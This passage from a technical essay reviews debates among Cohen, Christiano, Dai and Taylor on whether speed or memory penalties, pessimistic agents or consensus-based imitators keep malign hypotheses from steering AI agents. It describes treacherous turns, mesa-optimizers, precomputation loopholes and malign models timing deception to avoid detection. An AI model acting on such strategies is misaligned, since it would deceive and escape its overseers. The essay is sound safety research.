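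A more relevant experiment would use a single task. Researchers could look for the smallest network that predicts the results of every action, and the smallest that is accurate only about the actions a fixed agent takes. If the second network were smaller, this would be evidence against the assumption. Researchers could then require the second network to give false predictions about chosen untested actions and measure how much memory this adds.

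### Three possible verdicts

None of these cases supports the conclusion that malign hypotheses make the theorem false. The theorem states what follows if the Space Requirements Assumption holds, and its proof is sound. An altered operator who needs no more memory than $\mu$ is a problem for the assumption or the definition, not for the proof.

The assumption may instead be false, in which case the theorem is valid but doesn't apply. It is false if only recognisable features count, because a model can then be non-benign just by misjudging a message that nobody sends, which takes no extra memory. The theorem would then give no guarantee even against $\nu^\dagger$, unless someone repaired the assumption.

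The third verdict is that the theorem is true but "benign" means less than "safe". This verdict follows if any rule about events in the room counts as a feature, however contrived. It is hard to state this so that the altered operator is benign and $\nu^\dagger$ isn't, because the definition depends only on rewards and a contrived rule can copy the rewards of either. If someone managed it, the theorem would ensure, as Cohen intended, that the agent eventually sees no gain in affecting the outside world. But the agent could still plan with a model in which reasoners had decided, for reasons of their own, which answers should look worthless.

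## Can a penalty on computation demote malign hypotheses?

Simulating a civilisation takes an enormous amount of computation, and directly modelling one operator in one room should take far less. A prior that penalised computation might therefore give malign hypotheses much less weight. Christiano had written about a similar hope before Cohen's draft appeared, that the computationally simplest model of a box would be a physical model of the box. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, he called this plausible but wasn't very optimistic. Accurate physics also takes a lot of computation, so the penalty would reduce the weight of the intended model too.

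### Speed priors

Schmidhuber (2002) thought Solomonoff's prior was too weak a basis for practical inference because it places no limit on time or memory. Earlier researchers had added limits such as polynomial running time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, but he saw no obvious justification for them. He proposed a speed prior, which favours data that a computer can produce quickly.

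A simple penalty of this kind divides the weight of a program $p$ by its running time $t(p)$:

$$w(p) \propto \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p)}$$

Doubling a program's running time then adds one bit to its penalty, as much as making the program one bit longer. Cohen's draft penalized slow programs much more heavily, multiplying a model's weight by a constant $\beta$, between 0 and 1, for every step the model could take in an episode.

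| Steps | Cost if the weight is divided by time | Cost if each step multiplies the weight by 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 1.4 bits |
| 1 million | 20 bits | 1,400 bits |
| $10^{15}$ | 50 bits | 1.4 trillion bits |

Suppose a model of the room needs $10^{15}$ steps and a model of a civilisation needs $10^{50}$. Dividing by time puts the civilisation 116 bits further behind, which a malign hypothesis could offset with a short enough program. Under the draft's penalty, the civilisation would be about $10^{47}$ bits behind, which no realistic saving in program length could offset.

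Cohen needed a new speed prior because BoMAI plans with a single model. Existing speed priors give zero probability to every infinite sequence, so they give zero probability to a true environment that never stops. A Bayes mixture still predicts surprisingly well with such a prior, but as far as Cohen could tell, a MAP agent does not. He therefore penalised the number of computation steps per episode instead of the total. The true environment takes a limited number of steps in each episode, so it keeps some prior weight however long it runs.

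### Three versions of BoMAI's prior

In the first draft, from early 2019, the weight of a world-model was roughly

$$w(\nu) \propto 2^{-K(s)}\,\beta^{\ell}$$

Here $s$ is a description of the model's Turing machine, $K(s)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints this description, and $\ell$ is the number of steps the machine may take per episode. The penalty covers only the machine's own steps, so the program that prints $s$ can run for any length of time without increasing the penalty.

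Christiano found that this free preprocessing made the penalty almost useless. He assumed that the intended physics needs at least $10^{15}$ steps per episode, since it has to simulate a human throughout, and that $\beta$ is below 0.999. The intended model then loses at least

$$10^{15}\times\ln\frac{1}{0.999} \approx 10^{12}\ \text{nats}$$

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. A slightly longer program can avoid most of this loss. It contains the same physics and a number $N$, works out the predictions for every possible course of the first $N$ episodes, and prints a machine with all the answers in a lookup table. During an episode, the machine only has to look up the answer.

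The extra length is a few bits plus the description length of $N$, and even a huge number can have a short description. The number $10^{100}$ might take 30 bits, and a table for that many episodes would save a trillion nats. The penalty matters only once every sufficiently large $N$ takes about $10^{12}$ bits to describe. Christiano calculated that this happens after $BB(10^{12})$ episodes, and the agent would become extremely intelligent long before then. The busy beaver function $BB$ gives roughly the largest number that a program of a given length can print, and it grows faster than any computable function.

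Christiano thought that simulated reasoners would probably take over this prior at some finite time. Preprocessing before the first episode carries no penalty, so a simulated civilisation could use it to evolve, study our world and design a fast predictor.

Cohen remembered thinking about precomputation but hadn't noticed how bad the problem is before the limit is reached. The precomputation argument led him to concede a one in five chance that malign hypotheses dominate the draft's prior. His estimate wasn't higher partly because he still found the draft's Natural Prior Assumption fairly plausible. The assumption concerns the choice of the universal machine that defines simplicity, and Cohen suggested one that reads descriptions in English. He later renamed it the No Grue Assumption, after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to green things before a certain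 date and to blue things afterwards. A treacherous turn has the same form and would look simple only in an odd language.

Cohen's first repair was to penalise preprocessing at a reduced rate:

$$\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=s} 2^{-\ell(p)}\,\beta^{\,c\,T(p)}$$

$T(p)$ is the time program $p$ takes to print $s$ on the universal machine $U$, and $c$ sets the rate. Cohen suggested $\beta=0.9$ and $c=1/20$. If a program somehow knew which actions the agent would take, preparing the answers for $d$ episodes would be penalized $d/20$ times as much as computing them during the episodes, so preparing them would be an advantage for at most 20 episodes. A program that had to prepare for every possible sequence of actions would do far worse. Christiano added that the program would also have to foresee the random events in its observations, which seemed much harder than predicting the agent. Cohen welcomed this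 but didn't want a design that would fail in a deterministic world.

In the May 2019 version, Cohen instead replaced $K(s)$ with a measure based on the number of internal states of the model's own machine. A machine that starts with an empty tape has to store a lookup table in its states, so a large table now makes the machine more complex. He made this change because of Christiano's point about strange behaviour at finite times, and he thought it also made the No Grue Assumption easier to assess.

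Both 2019 versions required the operator to leave through an antechamber that could make him forget the episode. If it did, a model that had simulated what he would do with his memories intact would have wasted computation, and the time penalty would count against it. In the version published in 2020, Cohen and colleagues penalised a model's memory use during the episode instead of its computation time. Cohen called this prior "much better", because it needed neither the antechamber nor the two assumptions about useless computation and grue.

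But the prior in the published BoMAI doesn't penalise computation time, so the 2019 arguments that a civilisation would be too slow don't apply to it. They would matter again if BoMAI's designers restored a time penalty.

### Where does a fast predictor come from?

Even if programs can't store their answers without penalty, an honest model may not rank first. As far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer needs exponentially many steps to simulate a quantum system. Dai worried that a model with the true physics would therefore start with so little weight that the agent could never receive enough messages to rank it first, and that a faster approximation would take its place. He had argued that the shortest program for such an approximation might contain an alien superintelligence that invents it.

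Cohen answered by comparing two algorithms. Algorithm A is the alien's method for predicting the operator. Algorithm B simulates the alien's decision to use A, runs A, and at some point works out when to make a treacherous turn. B is slower because it does everything A does and more, so the speed penalty should rank A above B.

Dai agreed that B was slower but thought it might also be much shorter. If $\beta$ were close enough to 1 for a model of computationally demanding physics to prevail in a reasonable time, the difference in speed would hardly matter, and the shorter program would have more weight.

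Christiano stated the advantage in bits. Suppose physics takes $n$ bits to specify and a reasonable fast approximation takes $N$ bits, with $N$ far larger than $n$. A program that contains the approximation needs $N$ bits, while one that contains a reasoner who can derive it needs only $n$ bits for physics plus the bits for the reasoner.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that physics takes 1,000 bits, the approximation a million, and the code for a simple scientist 5,000. The scientist's program contains both the physics and the scientist, so it is 994,000 bits shorter than the approximation. With $\beta=0.9$, the penalty is 0.15 bits for each extra step per episode, so the program can use about 6.5 million extra steps per episode before the penalty cancels that advantage. That's far too few to simulate the evolution of a civilisation, but it might be enough for a small program that reasons.

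Cohen thought the comparison was unfair because it set a scientist who had already learned about the world against a speed prior that had not yet seen any data. He held that good reasoning is Bayesian updating, and that the agent's own prior would improve in the same way. Christiano replied that he was referring to what the scientist does after inferring the physics from data, which is to work out which approximations are close to it without having to test each one on the data. A speed prior can do this only if one of its hypotheses does the reasoning, and such a hypothesis might be malign.

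Cohen then described an honest program that could take the same shortcut. It specifies the physics and adds an instruction, only a few bits long, to search all fast models for the one that best approximates it. The program contains no agents with aims. Christiano objected that such an exhaustive search would take so long that a speed prior would give the program almost no weight. A cleverer search would be faster, he said, but any competent reasoner who knew the physics could also do it. He asked whether Cohen had in mind a search algorithm that no reasoner would beat on length or speed. Cohen had no particular algorithm to offer, but he expected one to exist because the powerful methods that people have found useful tend to have short descriptions.

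Christiano later noted that he had misunderstood a detail of Cohen's prior, and the lack of a penalty on preprocessing does matter here. In the first draft, an honest program could do the exhaustive search before the first episode without being penalized. If preprocessing were penalized with $\beta=0.9$ and $c=1/20$, every 130 or so steps of the search would add one bit to the program's penalty. Cohen didn't think that penalizing preprocessing would change the argument. But the penalty on an exhaustive search would be prohibitively large, so closing the loophole that Christiano had found would also remove Cohen's simplest honest rival to the reasoners.

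Another reason Cohen doubted that the reasoners would win is that they have to guess how the agent's prior trades accuracy against speed. If their predictor is too slow, the penalty sets it back, and if it is too crude, more accurate models overtake it. He thought their best plan was to match the agent's prior and rely on the anthropic update and their choice of targets for an advantage.

### Can reasoners run at full speed?

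How far B falls behind A depends on how much time the reasoner loses by running A indirectly. Cohen was 75% confident that evolving life in a simulated universe causes an extreme slowdown. He was 97% confident that running an algorithm on a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, at least doubles its running time. He also proposed the principle that the more general a system is, the worse it does at any particular task.

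Christiano didn't accept this. If every program in the prior runs on one universal machine, a hypothesis could let its inhabitants write code for that machine and then pass control to the code. This would hardly lengthen the program. He suggested a "use after free" in the physics, a common programming error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The inhabitants could exploit it to run their own code, as attackers do. Their predictor would then run as fast as any other program. Christiano granted that simulating the inhabitants might itself take too much computation. He thought this probably ruled out whole civilisations but not simpler scientists.

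Dai pointed out that not every universal machine allows this. The programming language C, for example, has no instruction that runs a piece of text as fast as compiled C. Christiano agreed, but he thought a speed prior should use a machine that can run arbitrary programs without much slowdown, for the same reasons that people want a universal machine. He would give up this property if doing so helped with safety.

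Cohen explained that each of BoMAI's world-models is a separate Turing machine with its own fixed rules. The inhabitants can't add rules, so they have to interpret any new algorithm step by step. Dai suggested that the machine's rules could already contain the predictor's most important inner loop, the short piece of code it repeats most often. No inhabitant would have to arrange this, because the possible machines include some with a useful loop built in, and those would rank higher.

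Suppose that the loop accounts for 99.99% of the running time and that interpretation makes everything else 100 times slower. The whole predictor then takes only 1% longer, but an exponential penalty on that 1% can still be large. If the predictor needs a billion steps per episode and $\beta$ is 0.999, the extra ten million steps add about 14,000 bits to the penalty.

Cohen saw a scale between two extremes. At one end, a simple universe in which life evolves has a short description but a lot of overhead. Building more of the predictor into the machine reduces the overhead but lengthens the description. At the other end, the entire predictor is built in, and the machine contains both "predict accurately" and "treacherous turn", which is longer than "predict accurately" alone. He argued that neither extreme was dangerous and asked for an example of a loop that would make some point in between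 dangerous, but nobody in the discussion gave one.

### Is there a safe and useful setting?

Dai asked whether any value of $\beta$ makes the agent both safe and useful. If $\beta$ is tiny, the top model is the fastest one, which copies random bits to the output. Cohen agreed that the agent would then predict coin tosses for a long time and be harmless. As $\beta$ rises, the agent starts to use better and slower models. Dai expected that a moderately small $\beta$ would exclude evolved life but favour a goal-directed AI written directly into the machine's rules. There might also be a range of $\beta$ in which the top model predicted well and had no aims, but he knew of no argument for this. Finding that range by trial and error would be unsafe.

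The two requirements can be written as inequalities. Let $\lambda=\log_2(1/\beta)$ be the cost in bits of one step per episode. Suppose that the honest model takes $T$ steps and that an equally accurate malign model is $B$ bits shorter but takes $t$ more steps. The honest model has more weight if

$$\lambda\,t > B$$

To be useful, the honest model must also overtake crude models that take almost no time. If its better predictions gain $g$ bits per episode, and we ignore any difference in length between the honest and crude models, it does so within $E$ episodes if

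$$g\,E > \lambda\,T$$

A value of $\beta$ can satisfy both conditions only if

$$E > \frac{B}{g}\cdot\frac{T}{t}$$

With $B=100$ and $g=5$, if the malign model is 10% slower than the honest one, a safe and useful setting exists after 200 episodes. If it is only one part in a million slower, the wait is 20 million episodes. If it isn't slower, no setting works. Whether a safe range exists therefore depends on the models' native speeds, which are disputed, and designers who don't know $B$ or $t$ can't tell where the range begins.

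Cohen advised designers to "approach from below" by starting with a very small $\beta$ and raising it. Dai replied that the designers could overshoot unless they knew how wide the safe range was. He also noticed that the agent converges on the most accurate model for every positive $\beta$, because the penalty is fixed and the advantage of accuracy grows with each episode. A low $\beta$ would therefore only delay the sequence of increasingly accurate approximations, and each new approximation would give malign models another chance.

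Cohen answered that the penalty has to outweigh a difference in simplicity between equally accurate models, not a difference in accuracy, and that in his proof a single $\beta$ works for all models. This is correct in the limit, given the proof's assumptions. But Dai was asking about the approximations that come before the limit, and he didn't think informal reasoning could settle that question.

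Cohen had an idea, which he labelled "shady", about these earlier models. An agent with no access to anything slower might as well treat the best probabilities that a computer can produce in $k$ steps as the true ones, and similar theorems might hold with the best $k$-step model in place of the true model. The agent would then become benign much sooner and could be useful with a computation budget comparable to a human brain's. If this failed, he expected a safe $\beta$ to make the agent useless but not dangerous.

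Cohen also proposed raising the amount of computation gradually. The designers would fix $\beta$ at a safe value and wait until the agent had enough data for human-level performance. They would then exclude all models that use fewer than $s$ steps per episode, and multiply $s$ by a constant $\alpha>1$ after each episode until the agent performed as well as a person. Because $\beta$ is small, the top model should always be one that barely meets this minimum. Cohen assumed that a malign model takes at least some constant factor longer than a benign model with the same approximate simulation of the world. He thought the procedure would then be safe for some $\alpha$ noticeably above 1, but said he needed to think about it more carefully.

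The minimum creates its own difficulty, because raising it can remove a benign model's speed advantage. Suppose that a benign model takes 500 steps and its malign counterpart takes 1,000. When the minimum $s$ reaches 1,000, the benign model is no longer allowed, and the malign one is as fast as any that remains. A different benign model could use the 1,000 steps for a better simulation, but its description might be longer. Since both models would take 1,000 steps, the result would depend on their accuracy and description length.

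### Correcting the prior in other ways

The only other approach Cohen could think of was to make the anthropic update on the agent's behalf. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, examined this idea in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. Her example also has a sealed room, where a person will think for a year and then write a message. People want to use a predictor to learn the message in advance.

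The first approach is naturalised induction, in which the predictor models itself as part of the world it predicts. It could then make the same anthropic update as the simulated reasoners, removing their advantage over it. But Taylor thinks this could lead to "simulation warfare". Alien civilisations could build many naturalised predictors, give them the data that people on Earth would be likely to provide, and follow it with a manipulative message. Most predictors that had received this data would then belong to the aliens, so the one on Earth should predict the aliens' message. Recognising simulations wouldn't help, since the aliens could build physical copies of the Earth, which Taylor calls zoos.

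Her second approach gives more weight to predictors whose users have more influence over the universe. A natural Earth should count for more than a zoo, because its inhabitants can affect more of what happens. But the designers would have to decide which parts of the universe matter before they had a predictor to help. If their measure of importance overvalued some region of space, the aliens could give their zoos access to it. Taylor was pessimistic about getting this right, and so was Christiano when they discussed it.

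A commenter on her post proposed a more modest correction. The agent could refer to its own source code while adding almost nothing to the description length. The hypothesis "find the place where this code is running" would then be short, and so would the intended model's pointer. This would only bring the intended and malign hypotheses closer in weight, and the agent would still have to deal with the remaining malign ones.

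Taylor's third approach is to penalize computation, which should count against a zoo because simulating the large universe around it takes a lot of computation. She doubted that a speed prior would be enough, because a hypothesis could instead reason abstractly about how likely the Earth is to be in a zoo, and a program that does this can be both short and fast. One reader asked whether the abstract reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens to predict what they would write. It probably wouldn't before the treacherous turn, when it only has to predict what really happens. For the false prediction, a rough idea of what the aliens want might be enough.

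A more severe penalty may work better. Taylor reports Christiano's view that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. Weight sharing means using the same learned numbers in many parts of a network. Convolutional networks do this, and a large enough one could run the Game of Life and any civilisation in it. Without weight sharing, training must set separate numbers for every step of the computation, so each extra step makes the network more complex. But the network must also learn the same fact separately in each place that uses it.

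The same idea leads to a question about minimal circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations, and its size is the number of operations. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that performs a task could contain a "daemon", a goal-directed subsystem that its designers didn't intend. One reason to think not is that the smallest circuit should build in every conclusion that doesn't depend on the current input. If a reasoner would always decide to predict honestly for now, a smaller circuit could predict honestly without the reasoning behind that decision.

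This argument is weaker when the reasoning also helps with the task, since removing the reasoner might then make the circuit larger. In the 2019 discussion, Christiano called it an interesting open question whether a penalty on circuit size avoids all such problems, and said his earlier attempt to answer it had been unsuccessful. He thought the only good arguments for computation penalties applied in the extreme case where only running time counts, not simplicity, because that rules out all reasoning. The more computation our physics requires, the harsher the penalty has to be. Cohen found it reassuring that someone else had hoped to eliminate daemons by favouring speed, since he had adopted a speed prior for other reasons.

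### A hard limit on running time

In the 2025 discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a commenter defended a simpler scheme. It gives equal weight to all programs of exactly $N$ bits that run for at most $T$ steps. A short algorithm still gets more weight than a long one, because more $N$-bit strings begin with it. The scheme is computable, depends only moderately on the choice of universal machine, and has an error bound like Solomonoff's if some program within the limits predicts well.

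Another participant objected that such a limit usually excludes our own universe as a hypothesis, because our physics takes far too much computation to simulate. The remaining hypotheses are whatever fast programs a brute-force search finds, rather than scientific theories of the world, and one of them may be a better method of induction with goals of its own. The first commenter was satisfied with any computable predictor that worked and noted that most science outside particle physics is a search for approximations that take little computation. The objector replied that scientists judge a theory by its own complexity, not by the complexity of the approximations they use to work out its consequences.

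They also disagreed about description length, much as Dai and Cohen had six years earlier. The defender argued that a general learner that finds and then runs a program is almost never the shortest way to write that program. The objector thought a description of a moderately complex world could easily be longer than a description of a learner.

When the defender cited the error bound, the objector answered that it has the same gaps as Solomonoff's, because it doesn't restrict when errors occur or what is predicted about actions that nobody takes. The objector offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why such bounds rule out goal-directed programs. The defender correctly pointed out that the bound limits the total expected error over all the data, but this leaves both gaps open.

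A hard limit would also undermine BoMAI's theorems, which require the true environment to be among the agent's world-models. A penalty keeps the true environment among them with a very small prior weight, so enough data can still make it the highest-weighted model. If a limit excludes it, the agent will always plan with an approximation, however much data it collects.

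## Does consulting a human when hypotheses disagree give a better guarantee?

If no penalty reliably puts an honest hypothesis first, an agent might do better to keep several of the leading hypotheses, act only when none of them counts against the action, and ask a human when they conflict. After the first BoMAI paper, Cohen and co-authors designed two agents of this kind. A malign hypothesis can't control either agent on its own, and the safety guarantees apply from the first step, but only if the true model is among those the agent keeps.

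### An agent that plans for the worst

The first of these agents, which Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, has no box and no episodes. It ranks its world-models by posterior weight and keeps them from the top down until they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total. (This $\beta$ measures pessimism and has nothing to do with BoMAI's memory penalty.) If the weights are 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, an agent with $\beta=0.9$ keeps the first three models. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case:

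$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

$\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of kept models. $V^\pi_\nu$ is the long-run reward that model $\nu$ predicts for plan $\pi$, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Such an agent avoids novelty, so it needs a mentor to show it what else is possible. At each step it draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were true. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent asking the mentor approaches zero, and that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would.

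Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be an event that a program could recognise from the record of observations, rewards and actions, within certain limits on time and memory. It might be the sending of a message that would cause some catastrophe. Nobody has to write this program or know which event to worry about. If $\mu$ is the true environment, then

$$P\left[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}\right] \ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

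The proof uses a hypothesis $\mu_E$ that makes the same predictions as the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, no data can distinguish the two, so the weight of $\mu_E$ remains a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the weight of $\mu$. If the agent keeps $\mu_E$ among its hypotheses, any plan that immediately causes $E$ has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then prefers another plan or, if there is none, asks the mentor.

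The agent always keeps the twin as long as the twin's weight is more than $1-\beta$. The twin can lose weight only if the true model $\mu$ does. The chance that $\mu$'s posterior weight ever falls to $1/c$ of its prior weight is at most $1/c$, because otherwise a gambler could make an expected profit by betting against the true model. If $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is $10^{-10}$ and $1-\beta$ is $10^{-12}$, the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever causing $E$ for the first time.

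BoMAI has to rank the intended model $\nu^\star$ above the memory-based model $\nu^\dagger$, although no data distinguish them. A pessimistic agent can keep both models, and it then assigns tampering no more value than the intended model predicts. Cohen and Hutter make this argument informally for a similar pair of models.

The earlier example of a malign model that falsely predicts zero for the honest answer shows how this affects off-policy steering. Here we assume the manipulative answer would cause a catastrophe, and we treat each message as a complete plan.

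| Message | True model | Malign model | Gloomy twin | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Manipulative answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentor's best answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The agent sends the mentor's best answer. Without the twin it would send the manipulative one, so planning for the worst prevents steering only if the agent also keeps a model that predicts low reward for the catastrophe. The malign model can still do some damage, because its false prediction of zero reward deters the agent from sending the honest answer. If the mentor never sends that answer either, the prediction may never be corrected.

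The theorem also doesn't protect against $E$ happening again, because once $E$ has happened and rewards have continued, the data rule out the twin. One could define a narrower event that hasn't happened yet, but its definition may take more bits, which would lower $c_E$ and require a $\beta$ closer to 1.

### An imitator that acts only on agreement

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, replace the reward-seeking agent with an imitator. Its hypotheses are models of a human demonstrator, each of which gives probabilities for what the person would do next. The imitator updates them only on actions that the demonstrator chose. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps the $n$-th model, $\pi_n$, if

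$$w(\pi_n\mid h) \ \ge\ \alpha \sum_{m\le n} w(\pi_m\mid h)$$

A model stays in the set if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more models.

The imitator takes each action $a$ with the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. These minimum probabilities add up to less than 1 if the models disagree, and the imitator uses the remainder, $\theta$, to ask the demonstrator:

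$$P(\text{imitator takes } a) = \min_{\pi'\in\Pi^\alpha}\pi'(a\mid h), \qquad \theta = 1-\sum_{a}\min_{\pi'\in\Pi^\alpha}\pi'(a\mid h)$$

Here is an invented case with two honest models and a malign one, at the moment when the malign model makes its treacherous turn:

| | Honest model 1 | Honest model 2 | Malign model | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight | 30% | 10% | 60% | – |
| Honest answer | 70% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
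| Request for details | 30% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Manipulative answer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

An agent that used only the MAP model would send the manipulative answer. One that sampled from the mixture would send it with probability 60%. With $\alpha=5\%$, the imitator keeps all three models. No action has positive probability under all of them, so it asks the demonstrator, who gives the honest answer. The malign model gave that answer zero probability, so its weight falls to zero, and the honest models' weights rise to 78% and 22%. If the same situation came up again, the imitator would give the honest answer with probability 60%, request details with probability 30%, and ask the demonstrator with probability 10%.

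A malign model can lower the probability of an action but can't raise it above the lowest probability that the other kept models assign. In BoMAI, a malign model could steer the agent just by lowering the scores of honest answers. Here, the lost probability becomes the chance of consulting a person, who may give the honest answer anyway.

Some influence remains. Suppose that honest model 1 is true and the malign model predicts a request for details with certainty. The imitator then requests details with probability 30% and asks the demonstrator with probability 70%. Since the demonstrator also requests details 30% of the time, the total probability of that message is $0.3+0.7\times0.3=51\%$ instead of 30%. If the true model $\pi^d$ is in the set, the probability of any action is at most

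$$\pi^d(a\mid h)+\theta\,\pi^d(a\mid h) \ \le\ 2\,\pi^d(a\mid h)$$

The reasoners can at most double the chance of an action the demonstrator might take, and actions the demonstrator would never take remain impossible. But the doubling can compound over many steps.

### How many questions and how many bad events?

Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions,

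$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3 \ \le\ |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)}+12\right)$$

As with BoMAI's exploration, the total number of questions may still be infinite. A second theorem gives the chance that the true model stays in the set throughout:

$$P\left[\pi^d\in\Pi^\alpha \text{ at every step}\right] \ \ge\ 1-\frac{\alpha}{w(\pi^d)}$$

This follows from the same fact about true models losing weight. The weights add up to 1, so the true model is in the set whenever its weight is at least $\alpha$.

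In a toy simulation, the imitator had about half a million models of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each client would quit once the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, with $\alpha=10^{-14}$, no client ever quit. The imitator asked about 487 times per run, or about 4% of the roughly 12,300 times a client needed a recommendation. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's bound for the same simulation is about $2\times10^{50}$, which is extremely loose for ordinary uncertainty. However, the test included no models that behave well until a good moment to deceive.

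A further theorem limits bad events. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control, it is also unlikely with the imitator in control, as long as the true model stays in the set and the world doesn't react to who chose an action. How unlikely it has to be depends on the number of steps $t$ and on the limit in the first theorem, which I will call $s$. The bound drops below 1, and so says something, only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about

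$$e^{-(t^2 s)^{1/3}}$$

With two actions, $\alpha=0.01$, $w(\pi^d)=0.1$ and 100 steps, that's about $10^{-7446}$. The doubling argument gives a better result here. Over 100 steps the imitator can multiply the probability of an event by at most $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, so an event with probability $10^{-40}$ stays below about $10^{-9}$. With these numbers, the theorem gives the stronger guarantee only after about 1.5 billion steps.

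Most existing theory on imitation assumed that the environment restarts after each episode and that losses are bounded. Some mistakes are permanent, and people may keep an event extremely unlikely precisely because it would be disastrous, so Cohen and colleagues drop both assumptions.

### When malign models outweigh the true one

The guarantees depend on keeping the true model. Suppose that malign models rank above it and together have $2^k$ times its weight. The imitator keeps it only if

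$$\alpha \ \le\ \frac{1}{2^k+1} \approx 2^{-k}$$

With $k=10$ and $\alpha=1\%$, the true model has about 0.1% of the weight and drops out. If the malign models all predict the manipulative answer, the imitator finds no disagreement and sends that answer without asking the human. Malign models that each rank below the true one can't make it drop out this way, however many there are.

Designers can start by letting the demonstrator choose every action for a while, and Cohen and colleagues recommend this as a way of raising the true model's weight. It removes models that make ordinary mistakes. But malign models that have predicted correctly lose nothing relative to the true one, so its weight can't rise above about $2^{-k}$. Taking that as the starting weight, and setting $\alpha$ a hundred times lower for a 1% risk of losing the true model, gives these limits for an imitator with two actions:

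| Malign advantage | $\alpha$ | Limit on the sum of $\theta_t^3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | $10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{19}$ |
| 50 bits | $9\times10^{-18}$ | $8\times10^{67}$ |
| 100 bits | $8\times10^{-33}$ | $10^{128}$ |

Each extra bit of advantage for the malign models halves both $\alpha$ and the weight of the true model. The limit is inversely proportional to $\alpha^3$ and to that weight, so each bit multiplies it by 16. An imitator that asked at every step would add 1 to the sum each time. So even with a 10-bit advantage, the theorem allows the imitator to ask at every step for longer than anyone could answer.

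The paper doesn't show that the imitator would need so many questions. Cohen and colleagues call the proof "fairly circuitous" and don't know whether a better bound is possible. They say the main weaknesses of their results are the choice of $\alpha$ and the assumption that the true model is on the list. They also have no general method for estimating the true model's weight.

The pessimistic agent has the same problem in another form. Its safety guarantee depends on keeping a model that matches the true environment until the catastrophe and predicts minimal reward afterwards. To be sure of keeping that model, the agent needs $1-\beta$ to be below about $c_E\,2^{-k}$. If the catastrophe takes 50 bits to define and malign models lead the true one by 100 bits, this threshold is about $10^{-45}$.

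### The discussion of the imitator

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Michael Cohen presented the imitator as a way to limit what mesa-optimizers could accomplish. A mesa-optimizer is a goal-directed system that arises inside a learned model, such as a simulated reasoner. The inner alignment problem is that its goals may differ from the designers'. Cohen didn't claim that eliminating mesa-optimizers in practice would be easy.

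Christiano replied with a case in which the number of questions can't be small. There are $N$ equally likely hypotheses about a person, one of them true, and $N$ decisions to make. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, the same catastrophic action is best under all the bad hypotheses. On each of the others, the right action is unacceptable under a different bad hypothesis and acceptable under the rest. Every decision therefore looks the same: one hypothesis disagrees with all the others, and it might be the true one. The agent has to ask about all $N$ decisions.

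So the number of questions can grow in proportion to $1/w(\pi^d)$, and Christiano thought the prior weight of a correct model of a person was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$. Cohen agreed that the dependence is at least that bad and said that his proved bound is worse. But he thought the case was an unrealistic picture of early learning. If the agent first observed a paragraph of text, he expected at least half of the models ranked above the true one to have predicted something else. If each observation eliminates a constant fraction of the competing models, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of $1/w(\pi^d)$.

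Cohen accepted that this phase might end, leaving only models that can predict correctly but err on purpose. The relevant figure would then be the ratio of the treacherous models' weight to the correct model's. He thought an overhead proportional to this ratio was tolerable. Christiano thought it could easily be fatal. If models take a trillion bits to specify, he wouldn't be surprised if the intended one took 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. The ratio would then be $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$.

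Cohen again argued that a treacherous model has to contain an accurate predictor, so he expected the intended model to be shorter. Christiano answered that a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it, so a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole.

They also disagreed about timing. Cohen expected many treacherous models to strike at the same especially valuable moments, so that one question would expose a large fraction of them. Spreading out to wear down the demonstrator would help them as a group, but no single model would benefit from doing its share. Christiano replied that a competent model would pick a time when fewer others were striking, because when everyone strikes at once the agent will almost certainly notice the disagreement and ask. Cohen compared the situation to firms that compete until none of them makes a profit. Christiano thought the comparison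 failed because these "firms" could move to a less crowded market.

I think Christiano's argument is stronger if the reasoners can predict one another, but Cohen also pointed out that, regardless of timing, the number of questions rises with the number of separate treacherous models and not only with their weight. If one malign model has a million times the weight of the true one, a single question can still interrupt its treacherous turn, provided that $\alpha$ is small enough to keep the true model. An enormous $k$ therefore makes the proved bound useless, but the demonstrator's job may still be possible.

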